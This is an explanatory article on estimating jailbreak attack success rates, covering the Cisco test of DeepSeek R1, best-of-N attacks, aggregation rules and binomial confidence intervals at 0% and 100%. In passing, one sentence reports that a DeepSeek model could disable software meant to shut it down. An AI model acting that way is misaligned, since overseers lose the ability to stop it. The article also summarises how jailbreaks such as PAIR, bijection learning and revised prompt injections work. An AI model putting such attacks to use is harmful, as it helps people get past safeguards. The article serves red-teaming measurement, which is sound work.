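# Statistical inference for attack success rates of 0% and 100% from small prompt sets

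## Attack success rates and the test DeepSeek R1 failed 50 times out of 50

The attack success rate (ASR) is the usual measure of how easily someone can get a language model to help with something harmful. A tester tries some technique for getting the model to comply with each request on a list of harmful requests, then reports the share on which the technique worked. Many such tests use only a few dozen requests, so the rate often comes out at exactly 0% or 100%. An attack that succeeds in 50 tries out of 50 could still fail on others, but the textbook formula for the uncertainty in a percentage, which works tolerably well for percentages near the middle of the scale, gives an uncertainty of zero at 0% and 100%.

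### Requests, attacks and judges

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network. Security researchers test these refusals by attacking the models, which is called red teaming. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

Researchers publish fixed lists of harmful requests, called benchmarks, so that different teams can run the same test. Andy Zou and colleagues released an early one, AdvBench, in 2023. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work, most of which used fewer than 100 distinct requests, and wrote a longer list. They had the model GPT-4 summarize the acceptable use policies of four AI companies, then used the summary as a guide to write, by hand,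 requests that would break laws or widely held norms.

The finished benchmark has 510 requests, called "behaviours". An image accompanies 110 of them. The other 400 are text only: 200 standard requests modelled on AdvBench and on a 2023 red-teaming competition, 100 that ask for copyrighted material, and 100 that come with a passage of background text. All 510 fall into seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation.

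Some benchmarks reuse requests from others. JailbreakBench, another widely used benchmark, has 100 requests. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it, and the other 55 are new. The prompt set is the requests a tester actually uses, which may be a whole benchmark or only a sample from it.

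An attack can be as simple as a fixed piece of text around every request. In an automated attack, a program writes a prompt, sends it to the model, reads the reply and, if the model refused, may try again with a different prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, with and without an attack. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 gave harmful responses to 30.0% of HarmBench requests without an attack and 72.5% with one. An ASR therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

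Somebody or something must then decide whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. This judge can be a person, a simple rule (such as a search for stock phrases of refusal) or another language model. Mazeika and colleagues write the judge into their definition of the ASR:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is one harmful behaviour, x₁ to x_N are the N prompts that the attack produces for it, and f(xᵢ) is the model's response to the i-th prompt. The judge c returns 1 if that response exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the ones and divides by N.

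Other testers count by request. They score a request as a success if the attack found any prompt that worked, then divide the number of successes by the number of requests. If an attack writes ten prompts for each request and exactly one of the ten works, the ASR is 10% by the first method and 100% by the second.

### Sampling error

Suppose that an attack would succeed on exactly 360 of HarmBench's 400 text requests, a true rate of 90%. A tester who does not know this rate tries the attack on 50 requests drawn at random. Over many draws, the average is 45 successes, but only about one draw in five gives exactly 45. Roughly four in five give between 43 and 47, which the tester would report as 86% to 94%, and occasionally the count is 41 or 49. The model and the attack stay the same from draw to draw, so the spread comes entirely from which requests were in the sample. Statisticians call this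 sampling error.

A perfect 50 is rare in this example, occurring in about one draw in 280. But if the attack would succeed on 392 of the 400 requests, about one draw in three would give 50 out of 50, and the tester couldn't tell from that score that the attack would fail on the other eight requests.

A confidence interval starts from the other end. The tester has one result and wants to know which true rates are reasonably compatible with it. For 45 successes out of 50, one common method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. The "95%" describes the method. If a hundred testers each drew their own 50 requests and computed an interval in the same way, about 95 of the hundred intervals should contain the true rate. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 79% and 96% in this particular case, although people often read it that way. (Several formulas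 exist, and they disagree most when the result is 0% or 100%.)

The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. A judge that mislabels responses, or a prompt set very unlike what real attackers ask for, can push the measured rate far from the true rate without widening the interval.

### The Cisco test

DeepSeek R1 was widely covered in the news in the last week of January 2025. It appeared to match OpenAI's best public models on mathematics and coding, and had reportedly cost about $6 million to train. On 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a security test of the model, as Dyos reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (2025). The Cisco researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. Cisco sells protection for AI applications, and the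 team ended its summary by urging companies to use third-party guardrails.

The researchers drew 50 prompts from HarmBench, giving each prompt the same chance of selection. They described the benchmark as 400 behaviours in seven categories, which matches its text-only part. They ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each prompt but did not state how many tries it had per prompt, and they promised details in a later post. Cisco defined the ASR as the percentage of behaviours "for which jailbreaks were found", so the rate is calculated per prompt.

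The team set each model's temperature to 0 to make the results reproducible. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of the next word, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. The test therefore doesn't measure how a model's answers vary when a user asks the same thing repeatedly at the higher temperatures common in ordinary use.

Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50. At the same price per request, all 400 would have cost less than $400.

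The attack succeeded on R1 all 50 times. The team also tested five other models. Each success rate is a share of 50, so it converts directly into a count.

| Model | Developer | Reported ASR | Successes out of 50 | Failures out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | between 36% and 96% | 18 to 48 | 2 to 32 |
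| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 | 32 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 | 37 |

Cisco published the comparison figures in a chart, which journalists copied with varying accuracy. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* gives the figures for Llama and o1-preview, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives the one for Claude. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributes the 86% figure to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a nonexistent model whose name combines GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A reader who commented under Cisco's post gave 86% as ChatGPT's rate, which suggests the figure is for GPT-4o.

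The table gives only a range for Gemini. The range comes from SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, which names all six models and reports attack success rates between 36% and 96% for the four other than R1 and o1.

The five exact rates in the table are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each model faced 50 requests. The team's description seems to say that they drew one sample and used it for every model, but the post does not confirm this. If so, a reader with the full data could compare the six models request by request. Otherwise, some of the gap between any two models is sampling error from using different samples. The post gives no confidence intervals for any model.

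There is a smaller puzzle about the sample. In their summary the researchers wrote that the 50 prompts covered six categories of harm, while their methodology gives HarmBench seven. They did not name the missing one. A small category could drop out of a sample of 50 by chance. Copyright could not, or hardly ever: it accounts for 100 of the 400 text requests, so a uniform draw of 50 should include about a dozen, and the odds against drawing none are more than a million to one. If copyright was the missing category, the team sampled from a shorter list than the 400 they described. (Or the summary is just loosely worded.)

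The team also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test did not vary the training method, so it could not check this. Journalists repeated the 100% figure within days, and by February it had appeared in a research paper, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

### Small prompt sets since 2025

All six models are now old, so the table should not be used to judge their developers' current models. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, although the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

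Cisco has also changed its own methods. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) put 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models, about forty times as many as in the R1 test. They published the half-width of each 95% confidence interval (the distance from its middle to either end) and used the largest to propose a threshold of 3 percentage points for flagging a change as a regression. The single-prompt attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, so no model scored 0% or 100%.

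Some testers now also measure whether models answer harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines results on harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would be useless but would still rank first on harmful requests alone, with an ASR of 0%.

Small prompt sets are still common, often because testers split a larger set by subject. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) has 20 prompts in each category of harm. Two DeepSeek models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored 0.0% in the same category, while their rates in other categories went as high as 75%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has 36 prompts per domain. To check that the prompts were harmful, the researchers had four current models classify or block them, across two datasets of five domains each. Of the 40 resulting counts, 39 were 36 out of 36.

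## What quantity an attack success rate estimates

A model can score both 0% and 100% on the same requests, depending on how the tester counts successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2, an early chat model from Meta, without any attack. With one response per request, the ASR was 0%. They then generated 100 responses to each request, using the same wording and a common default temperature, and counted a request as a success if any of the 100 passed. The ASR rose to 100% under a rule that passes every response without a stock refusal phrase, and to 50% under a stricter language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing each response was.

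These rates are all calculated correctly, but each estimates a different true quantity, which statisticians call its estimand. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about one estimand, so the tester has to choose the estimand before computing an interval.

### The four choices that define the estimand

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compares ASRs with survival rates in medical trials. Suppose that 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years. That figure describes the patients in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so they use it to estimate the survival probability in a wider population. An ASR likewise describes the requests in one test, and testers use it to estimate a probability that holds beyond the test. Chouldechova and colleagues call this the attack success probability, α, which is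 defined by four choices.

- **Success criterion (s).** An exact rule for which responses count as harmful. It is the verdict an ideal expert would give, and the judge in a real test is an imperfect substitute for it.
- **Distribution of requests (D).** Which harmful requests matter, and how often each one comes up. The prompt set stands in for this distribution.
- **Attack conditions (C).** What the attacker knows and can do, including the method of attack, the computing budget and the settings the model runs at.
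- **Aggregation rule.** How verdicts on single responses combine into a verdict on a request.

They call s, D and C together a probabilistic threat model. In computer security, a threat model sets out what an attacker wants and can do.

If the model L gives one response L(P) to each request P, the estimand is

α₁ = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D.

If the model gives K responses and any one of them is enough, the estimand is

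α_K = Pr[ s(L(P)ₖ; P) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to K ], with P drawn from D.

The two formulas share a model, a criterion and a distribution of requests, and differ only in the aggregation rule. In the Llama 2 test, that difference alone moved the rate from one end of the scale to the other.

### Coherence and validity

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence means the estimands are worth comparing. Measurement validity means each ASR accurately measures its own estimand.

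Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate incoherence with a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Huang's team tested a new attack, Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control the model's random choice of words. On a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it had an ASR of 89%, against 31% for an established attack called GCG. But Huang's team generated 392 responses per request for Generation Exploitation (8 from each of 49 settings) and only one for GCG. They submitted the most promising of the 392 to the judge. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. GCG produces 500 candidate prompts per request as it runs, so a more even comparison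 would have tried 392 of those.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of validity with a study by Chu and colleagues, who wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of AI companies. Chu's team reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded more than 80% of the time in the category of political activities, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy and found one that a model clearly could not comply with without breaking it, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. Many asked whether the model was able to do something, such as write campaign materials, and a model can truthfully answer yes without writing any. A high success rate on such requests is therefore poor evidence that a model breaks the policy.

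More data would not help in either case. With 10,000 requests, Huang's team would have estimated the difference between the two quantities very precisely, but the quantities would still not be comparable.

### From attempts to requests

The share of attempts that succeed and the share of requests on which any attempt succeeds are linked by a short calculation. Suppose that each attempt on a given request succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The request counts as a success unless all K fail, so

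Pr(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose a model complies on 5% of attempts and an attacker gets 100 independent attempts per request. All 100 fail with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so at least one succeeds with probability 99.4%. In a test of 50 such requests, the chance that the attacker succeeds on every request is 0.994⁵⁰, or about 74%. The measured attack success rate would then be exactly 100%, although the model refused about 4,750 of the 5,000 attempts. With only one attempt per request, the same test would have about an 8% chance of measuring exactly 0%.

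This matters for the Cisco test of DeepSeek R1, because the team counted by prompt and did not say how many tries the algorithm had on each. An attack could succeed on 50 prompts out of 50 because it nearly always works the first time, or because it usually fails but gets many tries. The formula is only a rough guide here, since a jailbreaking algorithm that learns from refusals does not make independent attempts.

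### Requests of unequal difficulty

The worked example gave every request the same p. In practice, a model may comply often with one request and almost never with another. When p varies between requests and each gets more than one attempt, putting the average p into the formula overstates the share of requests that succeed. This is because extra attempts add nothing once a request has succeeded, and add little for a request that almost never succeeds.

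The table shows three sets of requests. In each set the average chance of success per attempt is 5%.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 5% | Half at 10%, half at 0% | Smooth spread from near 0% upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 31% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 90% |

In the last column, about a third of the requests have a success rate below 1% per attempt and about a sixth have one above 10%. With 100 attempts per request, a 50-prompt test of such requests would score exactly 100% about once in 30 million runs, compared with three runs in four when all requests have the same success rate. A perfect score from many attempts is therefore some evidence that the prompt set contained few very resistant requests.

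The smooth spread is a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this family to predict how an ASR grows with the number of attempts. If a and b are the two parameters that set the shape of the curve, the expected share of requests that succeed within N attempts is approximately

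1 − c × N^(−a), where c = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b),

once N is large. (Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.) The parameter a depends on how many requests have success rates close to zero. In the table's last column a is 0.5, so the attacker needs about four times as many attempts to halve the share of requests still holding out.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) had explained this slow growth a year earlier in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They studied repeated attacks on several leading models using 159 HarmBench requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over requests, that chance shrinks much more slowly, because a minority of very resistant requests accounts for most of the remaining failures. The average shrank faster for Llama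 3 8B, which had no such minority because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed.

Feng and colleagues tested their method by making 100 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests and predicting the ASR at 1,000 attempts. Over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which substitutes each request's observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed, which is the same error as taking an observed ASR of 0% literally.

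They also found that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts, N. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text of a request initially had a lower success rate than one that uses a specially trained model, but it was ahead by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other attack. A tester who allowed one attempt and a tester who allowed 20 would have ranked the attacks differently, and both would have been right because they were estimating different quantities.

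Published prompt injection figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 show the same flattening. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads during a task. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt on a system that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78% after eight attempts. Either some targets resist almost every attack, or the attempts were too similar to count as independent.

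### The MaliciousInstruct experiment

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of Generation Exploitation's success came from its choice of settings and how much from repetition. They used two sizes of Llama 2 and the same 100 requests as Huang's team, from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark. For each request they drew 49 responses at each of the 49 settings, or about 240,000 responses per model. They then added two temperatures higher than any in the original study.

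On the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 20% at every sampling setting except the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings allowed more randomness.

Both results follow from how success was spread over the requests. At low temperatures a model gives nearly the same response every time, so most requests either succeed nearly always or fail nearly always. At higher temperatures the success rate fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above it for many others, so the average barely changed. In an extreme case, if 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate of single responses and the share of requests on which at least one of 49 responses succeeds are both 20%. If all 100 requests instead succeed one time in five,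 the first measure is still 20%, but the second is nearly 100%.

Huang's team concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues think repetition combined with randomness explains most of the effect. Their evidence is stronger for the larger model, because the single-response success rate of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model rose noticeably with temperature.

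Chouldechova and colleagues then asked whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the plain request. Chu's team had tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the best had an ASR of 88%, and many of the rest were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model the same 160 requests with no jailbreak, drew 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, and got an ASR of 83%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt an attack's reported advantage when the attack gets 50 tries and the plain request gets only one. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend sampling as many responses to the plain request as to the attack.

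### Reporting every configuration

Attacks have settings too, such as the template or the number of rounds, and researchers often publish only the best result. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) propose that researchers publish the results for every configuration they tried, along with two summary measures.

The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best ASR and the mean ASR, as a fraction of the best:

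VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

Maple and colleagues tried two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on small open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. In PAIR, a second language model keeps revising the request. They ran it with three templates and up to three rounds, for nine configurations. Bijection learning encodes the request, and they ran it in 36 configurations.

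| Attack | Target model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The third row contains results of both 0% and 100%. Of the 36 bijection learning configurations tested on Mistral-7B, 15 succeeded on none of the 100 requests, but at least one configuration succeeded on each request. A tester who tried only one of those 15 would have reported 0%.

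Both measures depend on which configurations the researchers include. Without the 15 that never worked, the mean ASR on Mistral-7B would be 27.3% and the VSM would fall from 0.803 to 0.663, even though the model and the best attack would be the same. Some of the gain in Union Coverage may come from repetition, because running 36 configurations also means making 36 attempts. To separate the effect of repetition from that of using different configurations, researchers would have to run the best configuration 36 times and count the requests it reached. Readers can still make these corrections themselves from a full table of results, but not from a single best figure.

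Researchers also do not use consistent names for these quantities. Some use "Top-1 ASR" for the share of requests on which any variant succeeds, and others use it for the success rate of the single best variant. If each of ten templates works on a different tenth of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 0% and 100%

Changing the attack conditions can move a current model from one boundary ASR to the other as easily as changing the aggregation rule did for Llama 2. In May 2026 the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a successor to R1, on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every direct request, an ASR of 0%. Three attacks then succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. One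 of them, which had circulated publicly since an earlier DeepSeek model, worked without modification and had an ASR of 100%. The other two each had an ASR of 99.6%.

Struppek and colleagues did not state how many requests they used. The percentages would fit 250 requests in five groups of 50, with one failure for each of the two weaker attacks, but that is a guess.

The 0% estimates how often the model helps someone who asks openly, and the 100% estimates how often it helps someone who has found the public jailbreak. A company worried about careless employees might want the 0% figure. That figure is close to irrelevant for anyone worried about terrorists, since Struppek and colleagues estimate that using the public jailbreak takes about 15 minutes.

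Smaller changes in conditions also affect the ASR. In 2026, Conley and Chang tested 15 models with single prompts and with attacks that continued over several turns of conversation. The ASR of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% on single prompts to 73.4% on multi-turn attacks, while the ASR of three Amazon models fell. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models.

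### The case for worst-case reporting

It is still reasonable to count a request as a success if any of 100 attempts works, because determined attackers retry. Software can send thousands of prompts, a refusal barely sets the attacker back, and one usable answer may be enough. For such an attacker, the 99.4% in the worked example is the relevant figure, and the 5% is misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports, from developers' own figures, that attackers given ten tries at a prompt injection still succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025, although the rate had been falling slightly.

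Real attackers can also revise an attack after it fails, which can work better than repeating it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injection on seven web-browsing agents with 1,024 tasks. Against an agent running Kimi K2, the original injections worked on 0.59% of tasks. At that average rate, 64 independent attempts per task would succeed on at most about 32% of tasks. An attacker who revised the injection after each failure succeeded on 95.41% within 64 attempts. The first-attempt rates were also a poor guide to which models would resist revised attacks. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had a higher first-attempt rate than Kimi K2, at 2.05%, but its rate under revised attacks was only 30.66%.

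Maple and colleagues call the argument for best-case attack figures the strongest objection to their proposal, and they would keep the best ASR alongside their two measures. They reply that the best single configuration still understates what a persistent attacker can achieve, because the attacker can switch to another configuration when one fails. The worst-case argument therefore favours Union Coverage over the headline rate.

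A worst-case success rate also requires a statement of how many attempts the attacker made (K), because "the worst case" has no fixed meaning when the rate keeps rising with K. A large enough K will bring almost any model that answers at random close to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a curve of successes against the number of attempts, which would show both the 5% and the 99.4%. They also warn that more responses give the judge more chances to count a failed response as a success. When one of them read the Llama 2 responses, about 42% of requests seemed to have a real success among their 100 responses, compared with 100% under the refusal-phrase rule.

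Another option is to measure the attacker's cost. In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, and the estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) differ by more than a factor of 100. Two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack, so their attack success rate would have been 0%. FAR.AI instead reported that it had found no universal jailbreak (one that works across requests) for less than an estimated $14,000, so readers know how extensive the search was.

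## Confidence intervals when every attack succeeds or none does

The textbook formula gives a score of 50 out of 50 a confidence interval of zero width, but an attack with a true success rate of 95% gets that score in about one test in thirteen. Better methods put the lower end of the interval for this score somewhere between 91% and 95%.

Suppose a tester draws n requests independently at random from a much larger pool, gets one verdict on each and counts X successes. The observed rate is p̂ = X/n, and the unknown true rate is p. Even if some requests are harder than others, each draw has the same chance p of producing a success, so X follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

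### Why the textbook interval has no width

The textbook formula, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 45 successes out of 50, it gives 90% plus or minus 8.3 percentage points. For 50 out of 50, 1 − p̂ is zero, so everything after the ± sign is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For 0 out of 50, p̂ is zero and the same thing happens at the other end.

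The formula comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve. The curve's spread depends on the true rate p, which the tester doesn't know, so the formula uses the observed rate p̂ instead. This causes little error when p̂ is far from 0% and 100%, but when every attack has succeeded, it amounts to assuming that no attack could have failed.

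The Wald interval fails even before the success rate reaches 0% or 100%. For 49 successes out of 50, it runs from 94.1% to 101.9%, which includes impossible rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the condition for this overshoot, which 50 requests meet when there are one to three successes or one to three failures.

A zero-width result lowers the interval's coverage (how often it contains the true rate). If the true rate is 98%, about 36% of tests with 50 requests score 50 out of 50, and the interval misses the true rate in all of them. The "95%" interval therefore has a coverage of about 64%.

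A larger sample doesn't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. It climbs to 94.5% at a sample size of 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one success, which make up about 15% of all tests. Their interval just reaches 0.5% at 591 but stops just short of it at 592.

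Textbooks warn readers about rates near 0% and 100%, but Brown and colleagues collected the warnings from 11 popular texts and found them defective. A typical warning is to use the formula only if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, which nobody can check without knowing p.

### Why the bootstrap fails too

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. The tester draws 50 results at random, with replacement, from the 50 observed and records their success rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded rates form the interval.

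If all 50 results are successes, every resample also has a success rate of 100%, so the interval again has zero width, however many resamples we take. Bowyer and colleagues found this when they computed error bars for models on a mathematics competition with 15 questions. Both the Wald and the bootstrap intervals had zero width for models that scored 0% or 100%.

Resampling only reuses observed results, so it provides no information about how much a failure would add to the spread when the sample has no failures. That information has to come from the binomial distribution.

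### The exact bound and the rule of three

If the true rate is p, the chance of 50 successes in a row is p⁵⁰. That chance is 61% at a true rate of 99%, but only 0.5% at a true rate of 90%. The lowest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is therefore between 90% and 99%.

The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a result this extreme less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance equal to 5% gives

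p⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/50) = 94.2%.

This is a one-sided 95% bound, because it uses the whole 5% allowance for error on one side. A two-sided interval splits the allowance, with 2.5% for each end:

p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/50) = 92.9%.

The two-sided interval for 50 out of 50 therefore runs from 92.9% to 100%. For 0 out of 50, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)⁵⁰, and the same steps give a two-sided interval from 0% to 7.1% and a one-sided upper bound of 5.8%.

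This is the boundary case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For any count x, the lower limit is the rate at which x or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly. Its coverage is always at least 95% and often well above, so it is wider than necessary for most true rates.

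The rule of three is a shortcut for the one-sided bound. Let q = 1 − p be the true failure rate. Taking logarithms of (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is close to 3/n. If all n attempts succeed, the true failure rate is at most about 3/n, and the same bound applies to the true success rate if all n fail. With 50 requests, 3/n is 6%, so if all 50 succeed, the lower bound on the true success rate is 94%. The 3/n bound is always slightly conservative. A two-sided version would use 3.7 instead of 3, because ln 0.025 is about −3.7.

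| Requests | All succeed, two-sided lower limit | All succeed, one-sided lower bound | None succeed, two-sided upper limit | None succeed, one-sided upper bound | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.2% | 74.1% | 30.8% | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 86.1% | 16.8% | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 92.9% | 94.2% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 97.0% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 400 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.75% |

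Doubling the number of requests roughly halves the width of the interval. The row for 20 applies to the FlagEval report, in which three models scored 0.0% in a category of 20 prompts. If those prompts were a random sample, each model's true rate could be as high as about 17%.

### The Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals

E. B. Wilson proposed a different repair in 1927. The Wald formula measures the distance between p̂ and p using a spread calculated from p̂. Wilson calculated the spread from p instead, and kept every value of p that satisfies

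|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval has a simple form when every attack succeeds or none does. If all n attacks succeed, the lower limit is n/(n + z²), where z² is 3.84, so 50 successes out of 50 give a lower limit of 50/53.84 = 92.9%. If none succeeds, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), which for 50 attacks is 3.84/53.84 = 7.1%.

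These Wilson limits match the exact two-sided limits to one decimal place, but this is partly coincidence, because the difference depends on the number of requests. With 10 requests and a 100% success rate, the Wilson lower limit is 72.2%, three percentage points above the exact limit. With 400 requests, it is very slightly below the exact limit.

The Wilson interval's coverage dips when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. With 50 requests, the lowest coverage near 100% is about 84%, when the true rate is just above 99.65%. At that rate, about 84% of tests score 50 out of 50, and their intervals contain the true rate. Nearly all the others score 49, for which Wilson's upper limit is 99.65%, so their intervals miss the true rate. Brown and colleagues found that this dip remains at every sample size and suggested a correction for counts close to the boundary, which leaves the interval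 for a perfect score unchanged.

The Agresti–Coull interval is a simplified version of Wilson's. The tester adds z²/2 imaginary successes and z²/2 imaginary failures (about two of each for a 95% interval), then applies the Wald formula to the new totals:

p̃ ± z × √(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ), where ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (X + z²/2)/ñ.

The imaginary failures keep the interval from collapsing to a single point at 100%. For 50 successes in 50 attempts, the adjusted success rate p̃ is 96.4% and the interval runs from 91.5% to 101.4%, so the tester cuts the upper limit off at 100%. For 0 successes in 50 attempts, the upper limit is 8.5%.

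This interval is easy to compute by hand, but it is wide, and its coverage near the boundary is higher than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found it the longest of the alternatives they compared. Its inventors, Agresti and Coull, designed it for elementary statistics courses, and in *[Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion]: Comment* (2001) they say they prefer the Wilson interval for practical work.

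### Two Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about the true rate before the test. Updating the prior with the test results gives the posterior, which describes what the tester should believe afterwards. A range that holds 95% of the posterior probability is a 95% credible interval. A reader who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside this range, which a confidence interval does not justify.

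For success rates, the usual priors are Beta distributions, because the arithmetic is easy. If the prior is Beta(a, b), then after X successes in n requests the posterior is

Beta(a + X, b + n − X).

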